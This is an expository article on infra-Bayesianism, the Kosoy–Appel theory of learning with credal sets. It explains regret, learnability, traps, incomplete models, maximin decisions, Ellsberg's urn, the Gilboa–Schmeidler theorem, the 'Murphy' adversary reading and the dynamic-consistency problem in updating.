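# Infra-Bayesianism: its main definitions and theorems, and why few are agreed to be central

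## Learning when no hypothesis matches the world

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe in full. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what will happen, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, in the simplest case, a set of distributions (a credal set). The agent rates each course of action by its worst expected result across the distributions in the set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began the theory in 2020, and experts still name different theorems as its main ones.

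Most of its definitions modify older ones from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting.

### Regret and learnability in the classical setting

At each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ an agent picks an action from a finite set and then receives an observation from another finite set. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) gives the example of a bird facing three levers, where the levers are the actions and the observations are "seeds" and "no seeds". A history is a finite sequence of action–observation pairs. An environment $\mu$ takes a history and a new action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. A policy $\pi$ takes a history and returns an action, or a distribution over actions. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to its actions and $\mu$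 gives to its observations.

Each step brings a utility $u_t$ between 0 and 1, which depends on the history so far. The discounted utility of a whole life is

$$U_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t u_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures patience: the closer to 1, the more the distant future counts. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The regret of a policy in an environment is the gap between what the best policy for that environment would earn on average and what this policy earns:

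$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}[U_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U_\gamma].$$

The agent's hypotheses form a class $\mathcal{H}$ of environments. The class is learnable if some family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor, satisfies $\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\mu) \to 0$ as $\gamma \to 1$ for every $\mu$ in $\mathcal{H}$. A patient agent can then spend some time finding out which environment it is in, and the reward it loses by doing so becomes a negligible share of the total. The standard example is a class of bandits, which are environments where each observation depends only on the action just taken, as when each of the bird's levers releases seeds at its own fixed rate. An agent can learn such a class by playing whichever action has done best so far and trying the others less and less often.

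A Bayesian agent also has a prior, a probability $\zeta(\mu)$ for each hypothesis. Its Bayesian regret is the average of its regrets, weighted by the prior, and the Bayes-optimal policy minimizes that average. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member positive weight, then the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. Some family of policies learns the class, so its regret tends to zero on each member, and so does its weighted average. The Bayes-optimal average is no larger, so it tends to zero too. Each hypothesis contributes $\zeta(\mu)\,\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\mu)$ to this average, so its regret is at most the average divided by $\zeta(\mu)$, which also tends to zero. The argument gives no bound for an environment with prior weight zero.

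### Why the world is not among the hypotheses

Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the true environment is one of the hypotheses, and they say a prior has a grain of truth when it gives the true environment positive weight. With such a prior, the agent's predictions about what will happen under the policy it follows converge to the true probabilities, by a classical theorem of Blackwell and Dubins on the merging of opinions. An agent that is part of the world it studies is very unlikely to have such a prior.

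Part of the trouble is that the world is more complex than any of the learner's hypotheses. Kosoy (2017) points out in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that a learner is always a more complex computation than any one of its hypotheses, because it has to compute with all of them to compare them, and the world contains the learner. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) stress in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the world also contains people, markets and other AI systems that may react to what they expect the learner to do. More computing power does not solve the problem. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment, but this makes AIXI itself uncomputable, so a world containing a second AIXI is not among the environments it considers.

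Self-reference creates a separate difficulty. If an agent had a perfect model of itself, it could read off its next action and do the opposite, which would make the model wrong. Kosoy made this argument in 2021 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast, and applied it to decision problems in which something predicts the agent. An agent that can be predicted cannot in general predict its predictor in return, so such problems are non-realizable from the start. Two agents that try to simulate each other get into an infinite loop for the same reason.

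Reflective oracles avoid the paradox, though not the size problem. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, defines it as follows. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability above some threshold, the oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below the threshold, and may answer at random if the two are exactly equal. Suppose a program asks whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the true probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, with the oracle tossing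 a fair coin. Agents with such an oracle can include one another among their hypotheses. But many different reflective oracles exist, and Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, objects that all the agents must use the same one, as if someone had designed them centrally to be compatible.

A learner can sometimes recognise a thing without simulating it, so size may not always be an obstacle. A commenter on Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gave an example. An unknown function takes a network of points and links and returns either the size of the largest group in which all points are linked, or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but a single query is enough to identify the function. Given a network of $n$ points with every link present, it returns $n$ in the first case and 1 in the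 second. Kosoy accepted the example but denied that it matters much. She replied that, outside contrived cases, it is very implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right as a judgement about practice, though it is weaker than an impossibility theorem.

### A learner that fails on an alternating sequence

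A small example shows that an agent can do well on a broad class of hypotheses and still do badly outside it.

An agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ earns utility 1 and action $b$ earns 0, whatever the agent observes. The observations are 0s and 1s, and all the agent's hypotheses are bandits. Suppose the agent's policy is to play $b$ until the observations break the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and then to play $a$ forever.

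On bandits this policy is nearly perfect. If $b$ produces 0 and 1 with equal chance, the pattern survives $t$ observations with probability $2^{-t}$. The policy loses one unit of utility at each step while the pattern lasts, so its regret is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,2^{-t} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/2},$$

which is about 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An uneven bandit can make matters slightly worse, but a coin that favours one side soon breaks an alternating pattern, and the regret never exceeds $2.2\,(1-\gamma)$. By the definition above, the policy learns the class of bandits.

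In an environment that produces 0, 1, 0, 1, … regardless of what the agent does, the policy plays $b$ at every step. It earns 0 where it could have earned 1, so its regret is 1, the largest value possible, however patient the agent is. Every hypothesis in the class gives a long alternating sequence such a low probability that the policy's behaviour on that sequence hardly affects its regret under that hypothesis. The same is true of any particular long random string, but the world is unlikely to produce that string, whereas real processes do produce alternating patterns.

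Adding a little noise to the pattern does not prevent this failure. A policy that keeps playing $b$ until more than one observation in twenty has broken the pattern is still harmless on every bandit, with regret that shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$. A somewhat larger class does not prevent it either. If we add all processes that a machine with finitely many internal states can generate, alternation becomes an ordinary hypothesis, which the agent must handle well. But a policy can then fail in the same way on another sequence that no finite-state machine can match for long, such as the one with a 1 at every position whose number is not divisible by any square above 1 and a 0 elsewhere.

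The policy is contrived, and nobody expects training to produce it. A Bayes-optimal agent with a prior over bandits would play $a$ from the start, since $a$ earns more under every hypothesis. Requiring Bayes-optimality rather than only low regret would therefore rule this policy out, but it doesn't make an agent safe in general. Gelb considers an agent that assumes coin flips are independent and has a uniform prior over the coin's bias. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next head a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If heads and tails alternate, the prediction settles at one half, which describes the sequence poorly but is the best the agent's hypotheses allow. If they come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the prediction never settles. At the end of each long run, the rule gives a probability of about two thirds to the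 side that is about to stop appearing. The estimate returns to one half only after a third of the next run, so the stretches of wrong prediction grow without limit as the runs double.

### Traps

Low regret can be impossible to achieve even when the true environment is among the hypotheses. In Hutter's HeavenHell environment, the agent can go left or right. It gets utility 1 at every step if its first action is left, and 0 at every step if its first action is right. A second environment has the directions swapped. A policy that goes left at the first step with probability $q$ has regret $1-q$ in the first environment and $q$ in the second, so its regret is at least one half in one of them, for every discount factor. Each environment is learnable alone, since the agent can follow the best policy for it, but the pair is not.

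Hell here is a trap, a state that the agent cannot leave and in which it loses a fixed share of its total utility. The class of all computable environments contains many such pairs, which is why AIXI satisfies no regret bound over it. Infra-Bayesianism does not try to solve the problem of traps. Kosoy lists traps and non-realizability as separate subproblems, with separate lines of research, and puts infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning under non-realizability. Theorems about learnable classes, classical or infra-Bayesian, therefore leave out the situation in which one early mistake is final, which is a serious omission for a theory of agents in the real world, where some mistakes can't be undone.

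### From incomplete models to infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's 2017 paper already contained the central idea, that a forecaster should learn whatever simple features a very complex environment has, even if it can't predict the rest. Her example is a binary sequence, numbered from 0, in which each odd-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the even-numbered bits follow no rule the forecaster could know. There may be no computable distribution that fits such a sequence, so Kosoy's hypothesis was the set of all distributions under which the copying holds with certainty. She called a convex set of this kind an incomplete model. Incomplete models can also restrict probabilities. For example, one might require only that each of three possible observations has a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This fits any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading with probability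 0.3.

Kosoy's main theorem is that, for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability one to any model in the collection that contains the true distribution. This holds even if an adversary chooses the distribution from within the model, taking the forecasts into account. The proof treats the forecast as the prices in a betting market, a method Kosoy adapted from earlier work on "logical inductors". Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets make money if the model holds and the forecast departs from it. Kosoy proves that prices exist at which the gamblers together make no net profit. No single gambler can then profit without limit, so the forecasts cannot keep departing from a true model.

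This job may not need sets of distributions. An alternative is Solomonoff's method of prediction, which averages over all computable hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight. Kusum, citing work by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, reports that the ordinary form of the method can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before, while a normalised form learns all computable patterns of this kind. For a version with a reflective oracle, Kusum proves that if a model computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of the next bit, the predictor's forecasts approach the permitted interval almost surely under every distribution that respects the bounds. The proof constructs a competitor that follows the model where the model makes a prediction and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. Because the predictor gives this competitor some weight, it can fall behind the competitor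 only by a bounded total amount. So for passive prediction, one rich enough prior can achieve much of what incomplete models do, but this result requires an oracle that no ordinary program can supply.

These results are about watching a sequence, but an agent also acts, and its actions change what it sees. In 2020 Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, set out to write a short summary of Kosoy's scattered notes on incomplete models. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* recounts that the mathematics did not work as it stood, that Kosoy found a more general object that did, and that the summary grew into five months of joint work, which they published that August. Almost all the ideas and theorems were Kosoy's; Appel filled out the proof sketches and wrote the text. Neither claimed to have invented the use of sets of distributions. Kosoy told AXRP that the starting point was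 imprecise probability, an existing field with uses in mathematical economics, and that the main novelty was connecting it with reinforcement learning. The notation of the 2020 posts is now obsolete, and Appel and Kosoy refer newcomers to Gelb's later series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

Infra-Bayesianism belongs to a wider programme, Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents in the hope of proving that particular AI designs are safe. Kosoy complains that people often equate the two. The agenda also covers limits on computing power, traps, and agents that care about things they never observe. It lists other approaches to non-realizability too, including "agnostic" learning, which requires an agent only to do nearly as well as the hypothesis closest to the truth would allow, and a closer study of simplicity priors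 such as Solomonoff's. The infra-Bayesian approach differs by keeping the incomplete model as the hypothesis and working out how to act on it. Under a set of distributions, a policy has a range of expected utilities, so the agent needs a rule for comparing these ranges.

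## Credal sets and worst-case expected utility

An infra-Bayesian agent compares these ranges by their lower ends and follows the policy whose lower end is highest.

### The lower expectation and the maximin rule

Let $\Omega$ be a finite set of outcomes. A credal set over $\Omega$ is a nonempty, closed, convex set $\kappa$ of probability distributions on $\Omega$. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) uses the same definition. Convex means that if $P$ and $Q$ are in the set, so is every mixture $\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Closed means that the set contains its limit points. When there are only two outcomes, a distribution is determined by the probability of one of them, so a credal set is an interval, such as all probabilities of heads from 0.3 to 0.45. A credal set with one member is an ordinary probability distribution,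 and the set of all distributions represents complete ignorance.

The lower expectation of a quantity $f$ is its smallest expected value over the set:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\kappa[f] = \min_{P\in\kappa}\mathbb{E}_P[f].$$

For the coin above, a ticket that pays 1 on heads has a lower expectation of 0.3, and a ticket that pays 1 on tails has a lower expectation of 0.55. These add up to 0.85, although anyone who holds both tickets is certain to receive 1. In general

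$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\kappa[f+g] \ge \underline{\mathbb{E}}_\kappa[f] + \underline{\mathbb{E}}_\kappa[g],$$

because the distribution that is worst for $f$ may differ from the one that is worst for $g$, whereas a single distribution has to be worst for the two together. Ordinary expectations always add up exactly. The gap is the value of hedging, and it accounts for most of what is unusual about the theory.

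If action $a$ earns utility $u(a,\omega)$ when the outcome is $\omega$, the maximin rule picks

$$a^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\,\min_{P\in\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim P}[u(a,\omega)].$$

For an agent that acts over time, a policy $\pi$ replaces the action and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments replaces $\kappa$, so the agent maximises $\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{E}}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$. The minimum is over expected values, not outcomes. A ticket on a coin known to be fair is worth one half under this rule, even though it pays nothing in the worst outcome.

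Kosoy uses the minimum because it guarantees that the agent's expected utility is at least the lower expectation if the true distribution is in $\kappa$. An agent that maximised its best case would have no such guarantee. Another known rule minimises the largest regret. This is equivalent to maximin after subtracting, in each environment, the best expected utility attainable there, so Kosoy treats it as a special case in which the hypothesis may depend on the utility function.

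### Why convex sets are enough

Someone who thinks that a coin came from one of two machines, one making coins with a heads probability of 1/4 and the other of 3/4, has two distributions in mind and not an interval. The convex hull of the two also contains a fair coin, which neither machine makes. Adding it is harmless. If $P=\sum_i\lambda_i P_i$ is a mixture of distributions from some set, then

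$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[f] \;\ge\; \min_i \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[f].$$

Adding distributions to a set can never raise its worst-case expected utility. Adding mixtures of its members cannot lower it, because a mixture's expected utility is at least as high as that of its worst component. Adding limit points cannot lower it either, because their expected utilities are limits of those of distributions already in the set. Kosoy (2024) concludes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that a set and its closed convex hull are equivalent for all practical purposes, and that the theory might as well use only closed convex sets.

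When the agent sees a sequence of observations, the mixtures must combine distributions over the whole sequence. Suppose the coin is flipped twice and a ticket pays 1 if the flips match. If the heads probability is 1/4 on both flips, they match with probability $\tfrac{1}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=\tfrac58$. The same holds for 3/4, so the lower expectation is 5/8 with or without the mixtures. Under a different hypothesis, the heads probability can take any value from 1/4 to 3/4 at each flip, depending on what came before. In the worst case, the second flip differs from the first with probability 3/4, so the lower expectation falls to 1/4. An agent can learn from past flips under the hypothesis that the heads probability is fixed, but not under the one that lets it change freely.

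### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known case for using sets of distributions in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3, black $b$ and yellow $2/3-b$, where $b$ is between 0 and 2/3.

| The bet pays 1 if the ball is | Expected value | Lower expectation |
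|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | $b$ | 0 |
| red or yellow | $1-b$ | 1/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent following the maximin rule therefore prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Many people choose the same way because they prefer to bet on known odds. No single prior gives an expected-utility maximiser both strict preferences, since the first requires $b<1/3$ and the second requires $2/3>1-b$, which means $b>1/3$.

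A narrower credal set gives the same two preferences, as long as its interval for $b$ has 1/3 strictly inside it. Suppose the agent knows that the urn holds between 25 and 35 black balls. The lower expectation is then 25/90, or 0.28, for the bet on black and 0.33 for the bet on red. It is 55/90, or 0.61, for the bet on "red or yellow" and 0.67 for the bet on "black or yellow".

It is less clear how much the experiments support the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the pattern is robust but far from universal, and some later experiments found it less often than its fame suggests. Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a rival explanation. People who are offered a bet in ordinary life have reason to suspect that the other side knows something or can influence the odds, and an ordinary Bayesian with that suspicion might choose as Ellsberg's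 subjects do. The urn example still shows that a coherent rule can produce these choices, and infra-Bayesianism relies on it for nothing more.

### Which preferences the rule can represent

Economists know exactly which preferences come from the maximin rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proved the theorem in a working paper, and the journal version appeared in 1989. The theorem concerns "acts". An act assigns to each possible state of the world a lottery with known odds, and to mix two acts is to toss a coin of known bias, whatever the state, to decide which of the two lotteries to play. There are six axioms:

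1. The agent can rank any two acts, and its ranking is transitive.
2. If the agent prefers $f$ to $g$, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state, and conversely. The name for this is certainty-independence.
3. If $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and some other mixture is worse.
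4. An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
5. If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. This is uncertainty aversion.
6. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

A preference satisfies the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function $u$ and a nonempty closed convex set $C$ of distributions such that the agent weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ exactly when

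$$\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(g)].$$

The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. With the sixth axiom, the set $C$ is unique too.

Certainty-independence replaces the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which allows mixing with any act. The agent's preferences over bets on the urn violate the stronger axiom. Bets on black and on yellow both have a lower expectation of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. The bet on yellow mixed with itself is still worth 0, but a half-and-half mixture of the bets on black and yellow wins with probability $\tfrac12 b+\tfrac12(\tfrac23-b)=\tfrac13$ whatever the urn contains, so it is worth 1/3. Full independence would require the agent to be indifferent between these two mixtures. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to full independence because it ignores this kind of hedging. Mixing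 with a constant act offers no hedge, and the weaker axiom still holds. When each bet is mixed half and half with a sure payment of $c$, both are worth $c/2$.

The proof turns the preference into a function $I$ that assigns a value to each pattern $f$ of utilities across states. The axioms imply that $I$ rises when utilities rise, scales with them, and increases by exactly $c$ when every utility increases by $c$. Uncertainty aversion gives $I(f+g)\ge I(f)+I(g)$, the same inequality that lower expectations satisfy. The separating hyperplane theorem then gives, for each $f$, a distribution $P$ under which the expectation of $f$ equals $I(f)$ and the expectation of every other pattern $g$ is at least $I(g)$. These distributions generate $C$, and the minimum expectation of $f$ over $C$ is $I(f)$.

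Replacing a set with its closed convex hull has no effect on choices, but because $C$ is unique, enlarging the set any further changes the value of some bet. The theorem leaves open where the set should come from, since $C$ is whatever set fits the agent's choices. Infra-Bayesianism instead starts with the set, as a claim about the world that may be true or false. The theorem also covers only a single choice, so it gives no reason to think that such an agent can learn.

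Philosophers and statisticians had been using such sets for some time. Isaac Levi introduced the term "credal set" for the set of distributions that represents someone's beliefs. Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability starts instead from "lower previsions", which can be understood as the most a person would pay for each gamble. The two approaches are mathematically interchangeable because, as *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) explains, each coherent lower prevision is the lower expectation of exactly one closed convex set of distributions. Using a set of distributions does not by itself require maximin, and neither Levi nor Walley was committed to it. Levi's rule, as Seamus Bradley notes in a thesis on decisions under scientific uncertainty, was "E-admissibility", which permits any option that maximises expected utility under at least one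 distribution in the set. With Ellsberg's urn, it permits a bet on either red or black. Walley favoured a still more permissive rule.

### A prior over several credal sets

An infra-Bayesian agent usually has several hypotheses, each of them a credal set, and an ordinary prior over them. If hypothesis $\kappa_i$ has weight $\zeta_i$, the value of $f$ is the weighted sum of the separate minima:

$$V(f) = \sum_i \zeta_i \min_{P\in\kappa_i}\mathbb{E}_P[f].$$

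On AXRP, Kosoy described an equivalent calculation that combines the credal sets into one. The new set contains every average, weighted by the prior, of one distribution from each original set. The lower expectation over the new set equals $V(f)$, because the worst average comes from choosing the worst distribution in each original set separately. Similarly, a Bayesian can average a prior over distributions into one distribution.

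The result is very different from taking a single minimum over the union of the sets. Suppose that the supplier of Ellsberg's urn reports that at least 40 of the 60 unknown balls are black. The agent gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the report is right and 0.1 to a hypothesis that puts no restriction on the 60 balls. A bet on red is worth 1/3 under both. The lower expectation of a bet on black is 40/90 if the report is right and 0 under the unrestricted hypothesis, so its value is $0.9\times\tfrac49+0.1\times 0=0.4$, and the agent bets on black. It acts as if it had a single credal set in which the chance of black ranges from 0.4 to 2/3. But the union of the two hypotheses is the unrestricted one, under which a bet on black is worth 0, so an agent that minimised over the union would ignore the report and bet on red, even if it were 99.9% sure that the report was right.

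Kosoy justifies assigning probabilities to hypotheses, despite assigning none within a hypothesis, by saying that the agent can weight the regularities it hopes to learn by simplicity, much as Solomonoff's method weights programs. The weights also determine how much the agent cares about doing well under each hypothesis, and one would naturally expect less of the agent under hypotheses that are complicated and hard to learn.

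### The charge of pessimism

The most common objection to maximin is that sensible people don't follow it. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but people don't base their decisions on that possibility. Kosoy replies that the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. One of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. Experience will support this hypothesis, and the agent will then use that limit when it plans.

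A hypothesis under which everyone is doomed puts this reply to the test. Let the agent give weight $\varepsilon$ to the hypothesis that a meteor will destroy everything, with utility 0 whatever anyone does, and weight $1-\varepsilon$ to a normal hypothesis under which policy $\pi$ is worth $V_N(\pi)$. The total value of the policy is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,V_N(\pi) + \varepsilon\cdot 0,$$

which ranks policies exactly as $V_N$ does. The hypothesis of doom has no effect on behaviour, and a hypothesis of guaranteed bliss would have none either. An agent that took one minimum over both hypotheses would give every policy a score of 0 and have no reason to do anything in particular.

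The example gets harder if there is still something worth doing before the meteor lands. Suppose a day of ordinary work is worth 1 without a meteor and 0 with one, while a day of farewell calls is worth 0.9 without a meteor and 0.1 with one. An agent whose only hypothesis is that the meteor may or may not come, with no probabilities attached, compares the worst cases, 0 for work and 0.1 for calls, and makes farewell calls every day. If that hypothesis has a weight of only 0.05 and the rest goes to a hypothesis that rules the meteor out, work is worth 0.95 and the calls are worth 0.86. The calls win only if the first hypothesis has a weight above one half. So Kosoy's reply holds up here, but it depends on the prior, and an agent with a badly chosen prior would still behave absurdly.

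Bayesian agents share some of this absurdity. Suppose one hypothesis predicts disaster unless the agent does $A$, and another predicts an equal disaster unless it does $B$. A maximin agent will take the action favored by the hypothesis with the greater weight, and so will a Bayesian with the same two hypotheses.

A related worry concerns opportunities that the agent only suspects. Suppose an opponent choosing bits seems to favour 1 over 0. A hypothesis that leaves the opponent's choices open never supports a bet on them. A narrower hypothesis, under which each bit is 1 with probability at least 0.55, supports an even-money bet on 1, with a guaranteed average gain of at least 0.1 per unit staked. If the agent can bet only once, it should do so only when the narrow hypothesis has more than ten times the weight of the open one, because under the open one it could lose its whole stake. In a long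 series, though, the agent can place a few bets and stop if it keeps losing. It then loses little if the open hypothesis is the best it has, and it keeps gaining indefinitely if the narrow one is true.

Maximin can be less pessimistic than it sounds. Suppose a student knows nothing about a question with five possible answers. Ticking the first box guarantees nothing, but ticking a box at random guarantees a one-in-five chance of being right. A Bayesian who thought all the answers equally likely could do no better. Grünwald and Halpern observe that worst-case solutions often coincide in this way with the Bayesian solution for a suitably spread-out prior, which few people would call pessimistic.

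These replies answer the simple form of the complaint, but a drawback remains. Within each hypothesis, the agent does not count on any good luck that the hypothesis doesn't guarantee, so in a world that is not adversarial it will sometimes turn down bets that a well-informed Bayesian would accept. The defense also depends on the agent having time to learn, so it does not cover traps.

### Playing against Murphy

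The 2020 posts call whatever picks the worst distribution "Murphy", after Murphy's law. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, takes this literally. On his account, an infra-Bayesian agent is an ordinary Bayesian that believes it is playing a zero-sum game against an opponent who controls everything about which the agent wants a worst-case guarantee. The "max" in the maximin rule is the agent's move and the "min" is the opponent's. Sets of environments are convex because an opponent who can choose either of two environments can also randomise between them. Wentworth complained that the published theory rederives a good deal of game theory in the language of measure theory, and that readers aren't told this.

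For a single decision, the reading is accurate and gives access to a classical result. Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games in which each player has finitely many options and may randomise. If $x$ and $y$ are the players' randomised strategies and $M$ is the table of payoffs to the agent, then

$$\max_x\min_y\, x^{\mathsf T}My = \min_y\max_x\, x^{\mathsf T}My .$$

The left side is what the agent can guarantee if it reveals its strategy first, and the right side is what it can get if the opponent does. Because the two sides are equal, neither player gains by seeing the other's randomised strategy before moving.

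Grünwald and Halpern prove a version of the minimax theorem for sets of distributions and use it to show that a convex credal set contains a least favourable distribution $P^*$ against which the agent's maximin strategy is also a best Bayesian response. Suppose the agent may bet on black, bet on yellow, or toss a coin to choose between them. Then $P^*$ gives black and yellow probability 1/3 each, and the coin toss is a best response.

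But $P^*$ cannot replace the credal set. Under $P^*$, a plain bet on black also wins a third of the time, so a Bayesian with that prior would be just as happy with it, even though that bet guarantees nothing. The same prior makes an agent indifferent in both of Ellsberg's choices, so it allows the usual choices but doesn't explain why anyone would strictly prefer them.

The coin matters because, in $\max_\pi\min_\mu$, Murphy chooses after the policy is fixed. He knows the coin's odds but not how it will land. Without a coin, the agent must choose black or yellow, and Murphy can fill the urn with the other colour, so the guarantee is 0. If Murphy had to fill the urn first and the agent could look inside, the agent would win at least a third of the time. The order of play therefore changes the value when there is no coin, and the minimax theorem does not apply.

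This affects infra-Bayesianism because much of the theory uses deterministic policies. Kosoy points out that using them loses no generality, because one can always count every randomised decision as a decision in its own right. The agent can randomise by choosing which odds to request from a random number generator, which is treated as part of the environment. Whether this helps depends on what the hypothesis assumes about the generator, since a hypothesis may allow it to be biased or allow Murphy to read its output.

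Murphy's options may also depend on what the agent does. In the robust bandits of Kosoy and Pathak, each hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ to each arm $x$, and in every round Murphy picks a distribution from $h(x)$ after seeing which arm the agent has chosen. The value of an arm is its lower expectation, and the value of the game is that of the best arm. Randomising between arms brings no benefit, because Murphy sees the result before picking a distribution. The game can be made an ordinary one by letting Murphy choose a complete plan in advance, with one distribution for every arm. Such a plan is not enough for hypotheses in which the outcome depends on the agent's whole policy, as when something has predicted it, and the order in which the players move then becomes part of the hypothesis.

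Kosoy warns that Murphy is only a mathematical way to represent aversion to uncertainty that has no probabilities attached, whereas the opponent in a game is a real agent. Murphy has no aims or resources beyond the set of distributions that a hypothesis allows. One reader of the 2020 posts reasoned that a maximin agent should destroy resources so that Murphy could not use them against it. That follows only if some hypothesis makes the possible harm depend on the resources left. Even then, the agent will destroy them only if the gain under that hypothesis, multiplied by its weight, exceeds the weighted loss under all the others.

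The game must also specify whether Murphy commits to a distribution before or after the agent makes an observation. Grünwald and Halpern show that the best strategy can differ between the two cases, and an agent that overlooks the difference may abandon its own plan as soon as it learns something.

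## Updating on evidence without abandoning the original plan

An infra-Bayesian agent rates whole policies, so in principle it could choose one before seeing anything and then follow it. A Bayesian agent can do something more convenient, which is to update its beliefs after each observation and choose the next action from the updated beliefs alone. The two approaches agree if the action the agent prefers after an observation is always the one its original plan prescribed. Economists call this property dynamic consistency. Bayesian agents have it automatically, because expected utility is a sum over the branches of the future and the best action on one branch does not depend on the others. A maximin agent has no such guarantee, because lower expectations do not add up in this way.

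### Conditioning each member separately

Appel and Kosoy's 2020 introduction illustrates the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". Its hypothesis allows two environments and assigns them no probabilities. In COPY, the agent earns 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, the agent earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

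| Policy | Expected utility in COPY | Expected utility in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads. The obvious way to update is to condition each environment on heads separately and keep both, since both gave heads a probability of one half. "Heads" then earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Each answer is worth 0 in its worst case, so the agent no longer has any reason to say "tails" as planned, although switching to "heads" would halve what its policy guarantees.

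A reader of the introduction suggested a small change that turns this tie into a reversal. In REVERSE HEADS, saying "heads" when the coin lands heads now earns 0.1 instead of 0. Matching the coin then guarantees 0.3, still less than the 0.5 from always saying "tails". But after the coin lands heads, separate conditioning makes "heads" worth 0.1 and "tails" worth 0, so the agent abandons its plan. If it foresaw this, it would give up as much as 0.2 in advance to commit to saying "tails".

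The conflict remains even if the agent can randomise. In the original example, an agent with a reliable random number generator does best by planning to say "tails" after heads with probability 3/4, which guarantees 0.625. After separate conditioning, it would choose a probability of 1/2 instead, but that policy guarantees only 0.5.

The trouble comes from the order of moves. Before the coin falls, Murphy has to choose one environment for both outcomes. If he picks COPY so that "tails" earns nothing after heads, he must also let "tails" earn 1 after tails. Separate conditioning lets him choose again once the coin has landed, so after heads he can pick COPY without also having to let "tails" earn 1 after tails.

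### What an a-measure records

Separate conditioning also ignores how well each distribution predicted the observation. Suppose distribution $A$ gave the observation probability 0.5 and distribution $B$ gave it 0.01. The agent can now take action $x$, which earns 0.8 under $A$ and 0 under $B$, or action $y$, which earns 0.2 under $A$ and 1 under $B$. If the observation had not occurred, the agent would have earned 0.5 under either distribution. Separate conditioning favours $y$, whose worst case is 0.2, over $x$, whose worst case is 0.

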